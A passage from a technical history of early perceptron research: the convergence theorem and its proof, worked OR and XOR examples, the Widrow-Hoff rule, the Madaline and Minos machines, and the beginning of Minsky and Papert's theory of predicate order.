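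Simulating the perceptron on an IBM 704 avoided the wiring but was slow, taking about 15 seconds per picture with 1,000 association units. Rosenblatt had already written in 1958 that the price of an association unit had to fall to "a few hundredths" of what conventional components allowed. By 1960 the Navy and the Air Force were paying a division of the Ford Motor Company to design simpler units from small magnetic parts.

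## The error-correction rule and the convergence theorem

The Mark I's operator changed the weights only when the machine gave a wrong answer. In a report of February 1960, Rosenblatt argued that if some setting of the weights gives the right answer for every training example, this procedure will reach such a setting after finitely many corrections. This result is the perceptron convergence theorem. According to Olazaran, the theorem and a similar learning rule from Stanford drew a considerable number of researchers into the field.

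### Changing the weights only after a mistake

The rule is simplest to state if the response unit has one extra input that is always 1. A weight of −θ on this constant input has the same effect as a threshold of θ, so the unit can learn its threshold along with its other weights. It outputs 1 when the whole sum is above zero. The trainer shows one example at a time:

- If the sum is above zero and the right answer is 1, or below zero and the right answer is 0, nothing changes.
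- If the right answer is 1 but the sum is zero or less, each weight rises by the value of its input.
- If the right answer is 0 but the sum is zero or more, each weight falls by the value of its input.

A sum of exactly zero counts as a mistake in both cases. Weights whose input is 0 do not change, just as the knobs of inactive units did not turn in the Mark I. A correction always moves the sum for that example in the right direction, but may not move it far enough. It also moves the sums for other examples that share some of its inputs, sometimes in the wrong direction, so it is not obvious that the process ever ends.

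Rosenblatt (1962) considered two sizes of correction. In one, the weights change by a fixed amount after each mistake. In the other, they change by just enough to correct the answer, roughly as the Mark I's operator did by running the motors until the lamp changed.

Error correction changes weights only after a mistake, so they stop changing once every answer is right. The alpha system of 1958 changed values at every showing, which favoured the class with more examples, and Rosenblatt later showed that this can undo even a perfect solution. Suppose figure A excites units 1 and 2, figure B excites units 2 and 3, and the right answers are 1 for A and 0 for B. Weights of 1, 0 and −1 solve the problem. If the trainer then raises the active weights at every showing of A and lowers them at every showing of B, and A appears ten times as often as B, each round of eleven showings raises the first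 weight by 10 and the second by 9, and lowers the third by 1. The sum for B therefore rises by 8 per round, and the machine eventually answers 1 for both figures. Rosenblatt pointed out that anyone who taught a perceptron the letters E and X with the frequencies of English text would have this problem.

### The theorem and its many proofs

Rosenblatt's 1962 version of the theorem applies to a perceptron with a single response unit and a finite set of figures that some setting of the weights can classify correctly. The figures may appear in any order, as long as each one keeps reappearing. Error correction then "will always yield a solution" in finite time, whatever the starting weights.

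The theorem covers the alpha system, in which a correction changes only the weights of the active units. It fails for the gamma system, in which the total of the weights stays constant. Rosenblatt's example is a machine in which each figure excites its own separate units and every figure belongs to the positive class. The weights of each figure's units must then add up to a positive number, which is impossible if the total weight starts at zero and stays there. Adding one unit that responds to no figure would solve the problem, since that unit could hold the negative weight. Rosenblatt found that in practice gamma systems generally worked at least as well as alpha systems.

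Rosenblatt admitted in a footnote that the original proof was not rigorous. He credited the later versions to H. D. Block, R. D. Joseph, Harry Kesten and others. Papert offered a shorter argument in 1961, but Rosenblatt found "several logical errors" in it and said that correcting them would make it longer. According to Hardt and Recht's machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021), Minsky and Papert later cited Papert's 1961 paper as a simple analysis of the theorem. Block published his proof in January 1962, and the mathematician Albert Novikoff presented a much shorter one that April.

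Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, called the theorem one of the most often re-proved results in the field and hoped to end the series of proofs. He recalled that early, unclear statements of it had made "reasonable men" doubt it. Minsky told the *New Yorker* in 1981 that he too had not believed the claim at first, and that he had "tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt for guessing it.

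### Why the corrections must come to an end

The theorem is that, starting from weights of zero, the rule makes at most (L/γ)² corrections. L is the length of the longest input (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and the margin γ is the distance from a separating plane to the nearest example.

Reversing the signs of every input whose correct answer is 0 lets the rule treat both classes alike. If z is an example's input after this step, the weights w classify the example correctly when w·z, the sum of each weight times its entry in z, is above zero. Every correction adds z to w.

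Since a solution exists, let u be a set of weights that classifies every example correctly. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any classification, so we can choose u to have length 1. Then u·z is an example's distance from the plane, which is at least γ for every example.

1. *The weights make steady progress towards the solution.* Each correction adds z to w, so it raises u·w by u·z, which is at least γ. After m corrections, u·w is at least mγ. Because u has length 1, the length of w can't be smaller than u·w, so w has length at least mγ.
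2. *The weights grow slowly.* A correction changes the squared length of w from w·w to w·w + 2(w·z) + z·z. The rule makes corrections only after mistakes, when w·z is zero or negative, so the middle term adds nothing. The last term is at most L². After m corrections, the squared length of w is therefore at most mL².
3. *Both can hold only for a while.* By the first step the squared length is at least m²γ², and by the second it is at most mL². So m²γ² ≤ mL², which gives m ≤ (L/γ)².

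The length of w must grow at least in proportion to the number of corrections, but it can grow at most in proportion to the square root of that number. If the rule also made corrections when the answer was already right, w could lengthen much faster and the square-root bound would fail. Novikoff's version also allows any starting weights, which change the limit on the number of corrections but leave it finite.

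The bound contains neither the number of weights nor the number of examples. Rosenblatt's 1962 bound does depend on the number of figures, and he called such bounds "generally quite poor" as estimates of the actual number of steps.

### OR and XOR by hand

The OR function is small enough to work through on paper. The weights for the constant input, x and y, listed in that order, all start at zero. The trainer repeatedly shows the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 in that order. The table lists only the steps that led to a correction.

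| Correction | Pass | Input (x, y) | Sum | Right answer | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | (−1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 3 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1, 1) |
| 4 | 2 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1, 1) |
| 5 | 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | (−1, 1, 1) |
| 6 | 3 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 2) |
| 7 | 4 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | (−1, 1, 2) |
| 8 | 4 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, 2, 2) |
| 9 | 5 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | (−1, 2, 2) |

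The weights (−1, 2, 2) give sums of −1, 1, 1 and 3, which are all correct, so the rule stops. In the notation of the first section, the unit has weights of 2 and 2 and a threshold of 1.

The longest input is (1, 1, 1), so L² is 3. The widest possible margin is 1/3, so the bound is 3 × 9 = 27 corrections. The run made only a third that many corrections, partly because the longest input never caused a mistake. Rosenblatt's bound for the same problem is about 45.

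For XOR only the last right answer differs, so the first three corrections are the same:

| Correction | Input (x, y) | Sum | Right answer | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | (−1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1, 1) |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

After one pass the weights are back at zero. The second pass repeats the first, and so does every later one.

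No weights can give all four signed inputs a positive weighted sum, because the signed inputs add up to zero and so their weighted sums must too. Joseph turned this observation into an exact test, which Rosenblatt included in his book. A solution exists if and only if the signed inputs cannot be made to add up to zero by multiplying each by a nonnegative number, at least one of which is positive.

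The rule can learn XOR if the unit also receives the fixed helper z from the first section, which is on only when x and y are both on. With the examples in the same order, the rule stops after 29 corrections, within the bound of 100. The final weights are −1 for the constant input, 2 for x, 2 for y and −5 for the helper. The convergence theorem applies to any classification that the fixed units make separable, but it doesn't help in choosing those units.

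### Small margins and large numbers of examples

The theorem does not establish whether a solution exists for a given machine. Rosenblatt proved that for any classification of on-off pictures, some perceptron can produce it, but his construction uses one association unit for every possible picture, which means 2⁴⁰⁰ units for a retina of 400 points. He also proved that if there are more pictures to classify than association units, at least one classification of those pictures has no solution.

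Even when a solution exists, the margin can be so small that the guarantee has no practical value. For example, *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) argues from Minsky and Papert's book that a perceptron learning to tell whether the number of lit points is odd needs at least 2ⁿ/n corrections for n points, or more than 52,000 for 20 points.

A guarantee of convergence in finite time still allows learning to be very slow. Rosenblatt also proved that a machine with finitely many possible weight settings will reach a solution in finite time, with probability 1, if each correction goes in a random direction. In his simulations, most of the machines corrected this way were still making mistakes after 2,000 training pictures.

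A solution becomes less likely to exist as the number of examples grows. Olazaran reports that Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford found that a threshold unit can memorise, on average, about twice as many random patterns as it has weights. Two of Widrow's students, Thomas Cover and R. J. Brown, confirmed this in 1964. Cover also studied the subject for the Air Force in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964).

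The figure comes from counting. Suppose there are N inputs and K weights, and no K of the inputs lie on one plane through the origin. Of the 2ᴺ ways to label the inputs, a threshold unit can produce

2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose K−1)].

For the corners of a square, N is 4 and K is 3, including the constant input. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, which matches the 14 of 16 rules that one unit can compute. When N is 2K, the unit can produce half of all labellings. With 100 weights, it can produce almost every labelling of 150 inputs, half the labellings of 200, and about one in a thousand labellings of 250.

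This is an upper limit on memory, and the Mark I fell far short of it. With about 100 association units for each response, it should have been able to memorise about 200 random pictures, but Rosenblatt thought it could handle only about 26 letters. Part of the explanation is probably that the limit includes labellings with very narrow margins, which require many corrections and finely adjusted weights to learn.

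### New examples

The convergence theorem covers only the training examples. Hardt and Recht describe a result that covers new examples. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis included it in their 1974 book, but it may date from a decade earlier. The result assumes that the training examples and the new example are drawn independently from the same source, and that the rule can separate whatever the source produces.

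Suppose we take n + 1 examples and set one aside at random. If the rule, run on all n + 1, never makes a correction on that example, then training without it gives the same final weights, which classify it correctly. Only examples that cause corrections can be misclassified when left out, and the mistake bound limits their number. The chance of an error on a new example is therefore at most the bound divided by n + 1.

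Hardt and Recht's version of the rule also adjusts the weights after a right answer if the weighted sum is too close to zero, so their bound on the number of corrections is (2 + L²)/γ². If L = 1 and γ = 0.1, the bound is 300, and after training on 9,999 examples, the chance of an error on the next one is at most 3%.

This result does not conflict with Rosenblatt's warning that a simple perceptron cannot generalise to figures that share no points with those it was trained on. If the source keeps producing such figures, the training set will include some of them. If they appear only after training, the training and test figures come from different sources and the result doesn't apply.

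### Wrong labels and inseparable examples

If no plane separates the examples, the corrections never end. Minsky and Papert's book includes a proof that the weights still stay within a fixed distance of zero for any finite set of examples, a result the statistician Bradley Efron had proved first. If the inputs are whole numbers, only finitely many weight settings lie within that distance, so when the examples repeat in a fixed order, the weights must eventually cycle, as they do for XOR.

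Someone watching the weights during training would see no clear sign of failure. Stopping at an arbitrary moment can leave the machine with poor weights just after it had better ones. Stephen Gallant's "pocket algorithm" of 1990 deals with this by keeping a copy of the best weights so far.

Data are often inseparable because the trainer sometimes gives the wrong answer. The proof above extends to this case if the machine sees each example once. Choose a plane that would separate the examples with margin γ if the labels were right. A wrongly labelled example falls short of that margin by up to L + γ. Let D be the square root of the sum of the squared shortfalls. After m corrections, the progress towards the solution is at least mγ − √m·D, and the length of the weights is still at most √m·L, so m is at most ((L + D)/γ)². Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published this bound in the late 1990s.

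Suppose that L is 1, γ is 0.1 and there are 100,000 examples. If 100 labels are wrong, D is at most 11 and the machine makes at most 14,400 mistakes. If 1,000 are wrong, the bound exceeds the number of examples, so it guarantees nothing. The Mark I's success with E and X despite a careless trainer is consistent with this, because the bound allows for the most damaging possible errors.

Finding the plane that misclassifies the fewest examples is much harder. Hardt and Recht note that it is NP-hard, so no method can always solve it in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size unless P equals NP, which remains an open question.

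The usual way round this is to minimise the hinge loss instead, which is zero for an example that is right by a sufficient amount and otherwise grows in proportion to how far the sum falls short. It is easy to minimise even when the classes overlap. Hardt and Recht show that the perceptron's correction is a single step downhill on this loss, to which the modern version adds a small penalty for large weights.

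### Testing whether a solution exists

Olazaran's thesis states that deciding whether a perceptron's adjustable part can perform a classification is NP-complete, and so takes a time that grows exponentially. This is wrong when the classification is given as a list of examples, as it is in training. Each example requires the weights to satisfy w·z ≥ 1. Finding weights that satisfy all these conditions is a linear programme, which a computer can solve in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

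The random wiring in front of the response unit makes no difference to training because the association units are fixed. The trainer can record which of them fire for each picture and use that list as the input. According to Hardt and Recht, researchers in the 1960s were already finding linear rules with linear programming.

Linear programming also reveals when there is no solution, which error correction alone never does. In *Linear Separability in Descent Procedures for Linear Classifiers*, Basu and Ho compared the two approaches on many problems from a public database. They found that the step-by-step rules had serious practical difficulties and preferred linear programming.

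Separability is hard to test when the classification is given as a formula. In *On the geometric separability of Boolean functions*, Hegedüs and Megiddo (1995) proved that deciding whether one threshold unit can compute a function written as an OR of several ANDs is co-NP-complete. No fast method exists for this problem unless P equals NP. A short formula can define the right answer for all 2ⁿ possible inputs, so listing them all is impractical.

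Separating even a finite list of examples becomes hard when a second plane is added. Megiddo (1988), in *On the Complexity of Polyhedral Separability*, proved that deciding whether two planes can separate two sets of points is NP-complete when the number of dimensions is not fixed. This result is relevant to adjusting two threshold units together.

### Correcting in proportion to the error

Widrow and his doctoral student Marcian Hoff developed another learning rule at Stanford. They published it in *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960) in June, about four months after Rosenblatt's report. Widrow told Olazaran that the two groups had worked independently. Widrow and Hoff's machine was a single threshold unit called the adaline, short for "adaptive linear neuron".

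Rosenblatt's rule compares the target with the unit's output after thresholding, so the output is either right or wrong and every correction has the same size. The Widrow-Hoff rule compares the target, usually +1 or −1, with the sum before thresholding. If the target is +1 and the sum is 0.2, the error is 0.8, and each weight changes by a small fraction of 0.8 times its input. If the sum is −3, the error is 4 and the change is five times as large.

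Olazaran says the adaline makes no change when its classification is right, but this conflicts with his statement that its rule minimises the squared error summed over all the examples. If the target is 1, weighted sums of 0.2 and 5 are both on the right side of zero, but both still add to that error. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, describe the rule as essentially a step-by-step form of linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data.

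For OR, with a target of −1 for the first corner and +1 for the others, the best fit has weights of −0.5, 1 and 1, which give the same dividing line that error correction found. For XOR, the best fit has all three weights at zero. With small enough steps, the Widrow-Hoff rule settles near zero weights, so every sum is close to zero, while the error-correction rule repeats a cycle of weights without settling.

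The Widrow-Hoff rule can also miss a solution that error correction is certain to find. Suppose a unit has one ordinary input and a constant input, and the input values 0 and 1 belong to one class and 2 and 20 to the other. Any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the classes. The best straight-line fit crosses zero at 5.75, the average of the four values, so the unit puts 2 in the wrong class. The example at 20 moves the crossing towards itself because a steeper line would give it a sum far above its target, which also counts as an error under the rule.

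## What the builders could not get their machines to do, 1960 to 1966

By the early 1960s three groups were building learning machines from threshold units: Rosenblatt's at Cornell, Widrow's at Stanford University, and one at the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI). All of them knew that a single layer of adjustable weights was a severe restriction. In a 1961 review that Olazaran quotes, J. K. Hawkins used XOR to explain the restriction and noted that the share of rules one unit can compute becomes "vanishingly small" as the number of inputs grows. One unit can compute 14 of the 16 rules for two on-off inputs, 104 of the 256 for three, and only 1,882 of the 65,536 for four. Hawkins thought adding layers was the most attractive solution, but nobody knew how to decide what the intermediate units should learn.

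### Weak and pure generalisation

Rosenblatt's 1962 book has a longer list of limits, and poor generalisation comes up most often. Rosenblatt used "pure generalisation" for a learned response that carries over to a figure sharing no points with the training figures, and "weak generalisation" for cases where the figures may overlap.

A simple perceptron is capable of only the weak kind of generalization. Suppose a trainer teaches it to answer 1 for squares and 0 for triangles of the same area, all on the left side of its retina, and then shows it a square on the right. Some association units have connections on both sides, so a few of those that fire for the new square also fired during training. But they were as likely to fire for a triangle as for a square, so on average the increases and decreases in their weights cancel, and chance decides the answer. Rosenblatt concluded that the machine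 works by an "approximation to identity", meaning that it gives a new square the right answer when the square covers nearly the same points as an old one.

### Size, teachers and cluttered scenes

Rosenblatt didn't expect more complicated networks to give new kinds of response, since a large enough simple perceptron can already learn any response to any finite set of pictures. It could reproduce the behaviour of a digital computer if someone trained it on every possible program, but it would not acquire the computer's logic, and would probably fail on any program the trainer had left out. It lacked the speed and efficiency of an animal. Besides poor generalisation, he listed four deficiencies: the machine might have to be enormous, training took too long, it depended too much on a teacher, and it could not pick out the parts of a complex scene.

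Rosenblatt illustrated the problem of size with the task of adding up a million digits. A simple perceptron needs a characteristic set of association units for every possible sequence of a million digits, and there are 10 to the power of 1,000,000 such sequences. A machine that reads one digit at a time and keeps a running total needs only 10⁸ states, because there are fewer than 10⁷ possible totals and ten possible next digits. He attributed the perceptron's excessive size largely to its inability to divide a scene into parts, and its long training to its poor generalisation.

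Rosenblatt wanted a model of the brain, so the perceptron's dependence on a teacher troubled him. The teacher has to already know the right answer for every picture, which he thought was far from how motivation works in animals.

Rosenblatt understood the problem of complex scenes least. People can separate a figure from its background even when both are unfamiliar. He listed the cues that seem to help, with relative motion first. The psychologist James Gibson had filmed talcum powder scattered on two sheets of glass, one behind the other, and viewers could not tell the sheets apart until one moved relative to the other. A simple perceptron has no comparable way to separate objects. If it has learned to name shapes and positions separately and is shown a triangle above a square, it may report the shape of one and the position of the other.

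Rosenblatt proposed connections running back from the response units to the association units. Once the response for "triangle" came on, it would favour the association units that had been active when the trainer taught that response, and these would favour "top" over "bottom". The machine should then describe one object consistently and ignore the other. This prediction came from theory and assumed that the machine had already learned each object alone and that the objects did not overlap.

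The book ends with 15 open problems. Rosenblatt considered most of them "mopping-up" operations, but he called two, separating figure from ground and recognising abstract relations, the "most baffling impediments". Minsky had made a similar complaint in a 1961 survey, which Rosenblatt recommended to his readers as "an entertaining statement of the views of the loyal opposition". Minsky wrote that randomly wired nets could probably never recognise "the class of figures having two separated parts", which is close to the question of connectedness that he and Papert later settled by proof.

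### More association units, differently connected

To obtain pure generalisation, Rosenblatt added a second layer of association units. Each second-layer unit receives signals from several first-layer units and fires if any of them fires. Those first-layer units all have the same pattern of connections to the retina, shifted to different positions. If a square in one place excites one of them, the same square elsewhere excites another, and the second-layer unit fires in both cases.

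The arrangement works perfectly only with a copy of the pattern for every possible position. On a retina of 20 by 20 points whose edges wrap round, that means 400 first-layer units for each second-layer unit. Rosenblatt calculated that, for squares covering a quarter of a very finely divided retina, five copies were enough for two squares with no points in common to excite more of the same units than a square and a random scatter of dots would. This is a modest achievement, because a square is much easier to tell from a scatter of dots than from a circle.

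Rosenblatt also wanted the machine to find the shifted copies by itself. With H. D. Block and Bruce Knight, he analysed a perceptron in which every first-layer unit has an adjustable connection to every second-layer unit. A weight grows when the first-layer unit is active at one moment and the second-layer unit at the next, and all weights slowly decay. Objects move smoothly, so a picture of a square is usually followed by one of the same square slightly shifted. Units that respond to the square in one position therefore come to excite units that respond to it in the next, without any teacher. The group kept working on this design after the book appeared. Kesten (1963), in *A Note on Probabilistic Convergence in Adaptive Four-Layer Perceptrons*, studied how its weights behave over time. To do this, he replaced the sudden jump at the threshold with a function that changes gradually.

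Connections within a single association layer can have the same effect. Rosenblatt's group tested this by simulating ten perceptrons, each with a retina of 4 by 36 points and 102 association units, all connected to one another. They showed each perceptron thousands of patterns, each followed by a copy shifted by half the retina's width, so that the two shared no points. They then computed whether a single training step on each of ten rectangular designs would let the machine identify the shifted versions.

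All ten perceptrons improved with exposure, so the effect was real. But their average accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing, because their learning rule favoured the wrong answer for figures with no shared points, and it peaked below 60%. This weak result is the best measured evidence in the book for pure generalisation. Rosenblatt also advised caution about the theory, because its equations assumed very large networks, long training and tiny changes in the weights.

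### Passing the error back

The other remedy was to train the connections between the retina and the association units instead of setting them at random. The trainer knows the right output for a response unit, but nobody knows what an association unit should do, since many combinations of active units might work.

Rosenblatt's "back-propagating error correction procedure" guesses each unit's error from the sign of its outgoing weight. Suppose a response unit is off and should be on:

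- If an association unit is on and its weight to the response unit is negative, it is adding to the mistake. With probability p₁, the procedure marks it to be turned off.
- If an association unit is off and its weight is positive, it could help. With probability p₂, the procedure marks it to be turned on.
- If an association unit is off and its weight is zero or negative, the procedure still marks it to be turned on, with a small probability p₃, so that no unit drops out for good.

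The marked units then correct their own incoming weights by the ordinary error-correction rule.

Rosenblatt used probabilities because he had proved that a learning rule without chance can get stuck. His example has two sensory units, two association units and two response units. The first response unit should turn on only for the first sensory unit, and the second only for the second. If all the weights start equal, both association units are always in the same state. A rule that uses only the information available at each unit must change both in the same way, so they stay identical and the machine never learns to give both answers. Unequal starting weights would also break this tie.

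He also proved that the probabilistic version reaches a solution in finite time, with probability 1, if a solution exists and the weights into the response units stay within fixed limits. As with the random corrections described earlier, the proof gives no useful indication of how long this will take.

Hard thresholds were a large part of the difficulty. An association unit like those in the simulations might have a threshold of 50 and ten incoming weights of 10. A picture that lights four of its points gives a sum of 40, so the unit is off. If each correction adds 1 to each active weight, the first two raise the sum to 44 and then 48, and nothing changes at the response unit. The third raises it to 52, the unit fires, and its whole outgoing weight enters the response at once. The same corrections may also have switched the unit on for other pictures that share some of those points, disrupting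 answers that were already correct.

A small change in an early weight usually has no effect on the error, but occasionally has a large one. The error therefore doesn't show how far, or even in which direction, to move each early weight. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, pointed out that the rule that later made training these weights popular uses units whose output changes smoothly.

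At Cornell, Carl Kesler simulated perceptrons learning to tell 20 horizontal bars from 20 vertical ones with only 20 association units, which is often too few if their connections are fixed. When each unit had four connections to the retina, training those connections made little difference. With 50 connections per unit, the fixed version did worse than the four-connection machine, but the trained version overtook the four-connection machine, using probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. If the probabilities were high and the threshold low, the network became unstable, because the early connections changed while the response unit was still learning to use the old ones. To reduce the instability, Kesler corrected the response weights first and passed the error back only if that failed.

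Rosenblatt also tried changing the wiring. The simulation kept a score for each association unit, raised it with some probability when the unit seemed to contribute to a mistake, and gave the unit new random connections when the score passed a limit. He called the improvement "not impressive", and the programs used so much computer time that he could run only a few. By the end of the book he doubted that any rule using only local information could train the early layers efficiently.

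### Madaline

Widrow's group at Stanford avoided the question of what the intermediate units should do by fixing the layer after them. Their Madaline, short for "multiple adalines", sent its inputs to several adalines, each with adjustable weights and an output of +1 or −1. A fixed device then took a majority vote of these outputs.

Because the voting rule is fixed, changing any wrong output to the right one helps, and the trainer only has to choose which unit to change. Suppose the right answer is +1 and five adalines have sums of 0.9, 0.4, −0.2, −0.7 and −1.5. Three of them vote −1, so the machine is wrong by one vote. The trainer corrects the third unit, whose sum of −0.2 is nearest to changing sign, and leaves the rest alone. If four units had been wrong, the trainer would have corrected the nearest two. This is an example of what Widrow and Lehr call the "minimal disturbance principle",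 that new information should disturb what the network has already stored as little as possible.

Two adalines joined by a fixed OR instead of a majority vote form the three-unit net for XOR from the first section. William Ridgway, one of Widrow's doctoral students, found in 1962 that the procedure usually reached a solution when the Madaline's weights could represent one. Widrow's group also found that a Madaline can memorise about two random patterns per adjustable weight, the same as a single adaline, so it memorises more only because it has more weights. The largest Madaline they built in the early 1960s had 1,000 weights. Each was a "memistor", a resistor that Widrow and Hoff had invented, whose resistance changes as an electric current plates metal onto it.

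This Madaline is still single-layer by the definition used so far, because the vote does not learn. Widrow also tried making the second layer adjustable. He described a design with 16 inputs and three outputs, meant to sort patterns into eight classes. The trainer first tried to correct the answer with the fewest possible changes to the first layer, and adjusted the second layer only if that failed. In 1962 Widrow reported that this worked well in experiments, but he had tested only a version with three adalines in the first layer and one in the second. Larger networks disappointed him. In 1989 he told Olazaran that "we tried to adapt layered neural nets, and never succeeded," except when the second layer was fixed.

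### Minos

The SRI machine began with a visit from Rosenblatt in about 1959. He was looking for engineers who could make a cheap adjustable weight, and he found Charles Rosen and A. E. Brain. Brain stored each weight in a magnetic core with several holes. Partly blocking one of the small holes gave many stable output levels. After some informal work, the group began a project for the US Army in 1960 to build a machine called Minos.

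Minos did its first processing with light. An array of 100 lenses made 100 copies of the picture, and each copy passed through its own photographic mask onto a photocell. The designers chose each mask to detect a particular feature. A threshold turned each photocell's signal into a 0 or 1, and these 100 inputs went to 66 threshold units through 6,600 adjustable weights. In the first version, each of the six output units took a fixed majority vote of 11 threshold units, much as in the Madaline.

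| Machine | Processing before the adjustable weights | Adjustable weights | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark I | 512 association units, wired at random | 512 | Motor-driven potentiometers |
| Madaline | None | 1,000 | Electroplated resistors |
| Minos | 100 designed masks | 6,600 | Magnetic cores |

In an early test, the group trained Minos on 75 slides of military map symbols, with five slightly shifted or rotated versions of each of 15 symbols. After 75 passes through the slides, it was still making about five errors per pass, or roughly 7%. A projector fault then ended the training, so it is unclear whether more training would have removed the errors. The result probably overstates Minos's ability, because the group tested it only on the slides it had trained on. With 6,600 weights, it might have been expected to memorise 75 pictures.

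Brain and his colleague John Munson also tried Minos on aerial photographs of tanks, and on deciding whether the number of active inputs was odd or even. Olazaran found the published reports too incomplete to judge how well Minos did. In their conclusions, Brain and Munson singled out overlapping figures, a form of the figure-and-ground problem that had baffled Rosenblatt, as needing new techniques.

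A later version of Minos had 1,024 lenses, so each mask could appear about ten times in different positions and orientations. A fixed OR combined the copies into one input. Rosenblatt's second association layer used the same method, but with randomly drawn patterns instead of masks designed by engineers.

### The argument over random wiring

Neither Widrow nor the SRI group used random connections. Widrow told Olazaran that he once took a small adaline to Rosenblatt's laboratory and solved "a little problem" in front of him and his students. When they tried the same problem on the Mark I, they had "a hell of a time". Widrow argued that random connections break up a picture's structure and make it harder to recognise. By his account, Rosenblatt would not be persuaded and replied that nature wires the retina this way.

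This is one participant's memory of an event almost 30 years earlier, and Widrow did not describe the problem. If a single threshold unit could solve it directly from the inputs, the adaline had the advantage, because random association units could only make the patterns harder to tell apart. On XOR the perceptron would have the advantage, provided one of its random association units happened to be suitable.

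Rosen's objection came from biology. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to particular local features, and Jerome Lettvin and colleagues found comparable specialisation in the frog's optic nerve. Rosen said that the first layers of an animal's visual system extract lines, areas and movement, so the SRI group decided to make Minos do something similar. Rosenblatt had designed the Mark I before these findings, but he took account of them in his 1962 book. He had moved closer to his critics than Widrow's story suggests, writing that a perceptron with several layers and suitable geometric constraints on its connections could recognise detailed patterns far more efficiently than a randomly wired one.

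### Adaptive filters and a robot

Widrow said he left neural networks in the mid-1960s because he could not train several layers and because the Widrow-Hoff learning rule was succeeding in adaptive filters. An adaptive filter is an adaline without the threshold. It multiplies recent samples of a signal by adjustable weights and adds them up, and the rule adjusts the weights to bring the sum closer to a desired signal. With one layer and no threshold, the average squared error changes smoothly with the weights and has no false low points where the rule could get stuck.

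Widrow's group used adaptive filters in antennas that learned to reduce their sensitivity in the direction of a jamming signal. "It worked unequivocally, you can prove it mathematically," he recalled. At Bell Laboratories, Robert Lucky and others applied adaptive filters to telephone lines. Since every line distorts signals differently, a filter in the receiving modem has to adjust itself to the line in use. Widrow said this let the same channel carry four times as much data.

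The SRI group stopped for similar reasons, while its money was also running out. Rosen remembered that it was "getting harder to do a little more each time". Nils Nilsson, who worked on the theory, thought they had gone about as far as they could. Both recollections date from 1989, when training several layers had become the field's great success, and hindsight may have made the lack of such a method seem more important. But Nilsson had written in his 1965 book on learning machines that no efficient procedure was known for adjusting both the threshold units and the strength of their votes.

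Another approach to vision had meanwhile impressed Rosen's group. In 1963 Larry Roberts, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, had written a program that turned photographs of blocks into line drawings and compared these with stored descriptions of solid shapes. Such a program begins with the parts of a scene, which perceptrons handled worst. After several months of discussion, the group decided to build a mobile robot. They hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. The robot, Shakey, used a television camera to update its internal model of a room full of large blocks, and planned its own route among them. When Peter Hart joined in 1966, the group had largely given up on learning machines and was asking what kinds of programs and stored descriptions a robot needs.

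## Minsky and Papert's measure of difficulty and the parity theorem

The convergence theorem covers only the classifications that a perceptron can represent, and it does not identify them. Rosenblatt had answers only at the extremes, for machines with an association unit for every possible picture and for machines with fewer units than pictures. An engineer could not use either result to determine whether a machine of a given design can distinguish a figure in one piece from a figure in two pieces.

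Minsky and Papert took up this question in their 1967 paper, writing that the large literature on perceptrons seemed to contain nothing on it. This was a little harsh on Rosenblatt, whose 1962 book discusses at length what simple perceptrons do badly. But he had mostly estimated how a typical randomly wired machine would perform, while Minsky and Papert wanted proofs about particular properties that held for any wiring. In the introduction to their book, they complained that theorists treated each pattern as just a list of weights. A theory built on such lists can do little more than count the patterns a machine can handle. As a result, they thought, few people had suspected that some simple and meaningful properties might be beyond any perceptron that anyone could build.

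To prove limits on perceptrons, Minsky and Papert needed a measure of how hard a property is for a perceptron. They first limited the width of the region that each association unit could cover, then decided that limiting the number of points it could cover was more interesting.

### Order

A figure X is the set of lit points on the retina R, which has |R| points. A predicate is a yes-or-no property of a figure, with the value 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false. "The top left point is lit" is a predicate, and so is "the figure is a circle". The support of a predicate is the smallest set of points that determines its value. For "the top left point is lit", the support is that one point.

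A perceptron, in Minsky and Papert's sense, starts from a collection of partial predicates φ₁, φ₂ and so on, which do the job of Rosenblatt's association units. It takes a weighted vote among them to compute the predicate ψ that the builder wants:

ψ(X) = 1 exactly when α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … > θ.

The order of ψ is the smallest k for which some vote of this kind computes ψ using only partial predicates that each depend on at most k points.

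A predicate with a large support can have a low order. "More than half the points are lit" depends on every point of the retina, but it has order 1, because a perceptron can compute it by giving each single point a weight of 1 and setting the threshold at |R|/2.

The definition of order limits only how many points each partial predicate depends on. A partial predicate may be any function of those points, including the many that no threshold unit can compute, and a perceptron may use any number of partial predicates with weights of any size. Proofs of impossibility are strong because the definition allows so much. If a predicate has a high order, no wiring or learning rule will let a perceptron with small supports compute it. A low order does not guarantee a practical perceptron, since the machine might still need an impractical number of partial predicates.

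### Why masks are enough

A proof about every possible function of k points can consider only masks, a simple kind of partial predicate that can replace all the others. A mask is true when every point of a given set is lit. These masks are unrelated to the photographic masks in Minos. If x and y are 1 for a lit point and 0 for a dark one, the mask of the two points is the product xy. The mask of the empty set is always 1.

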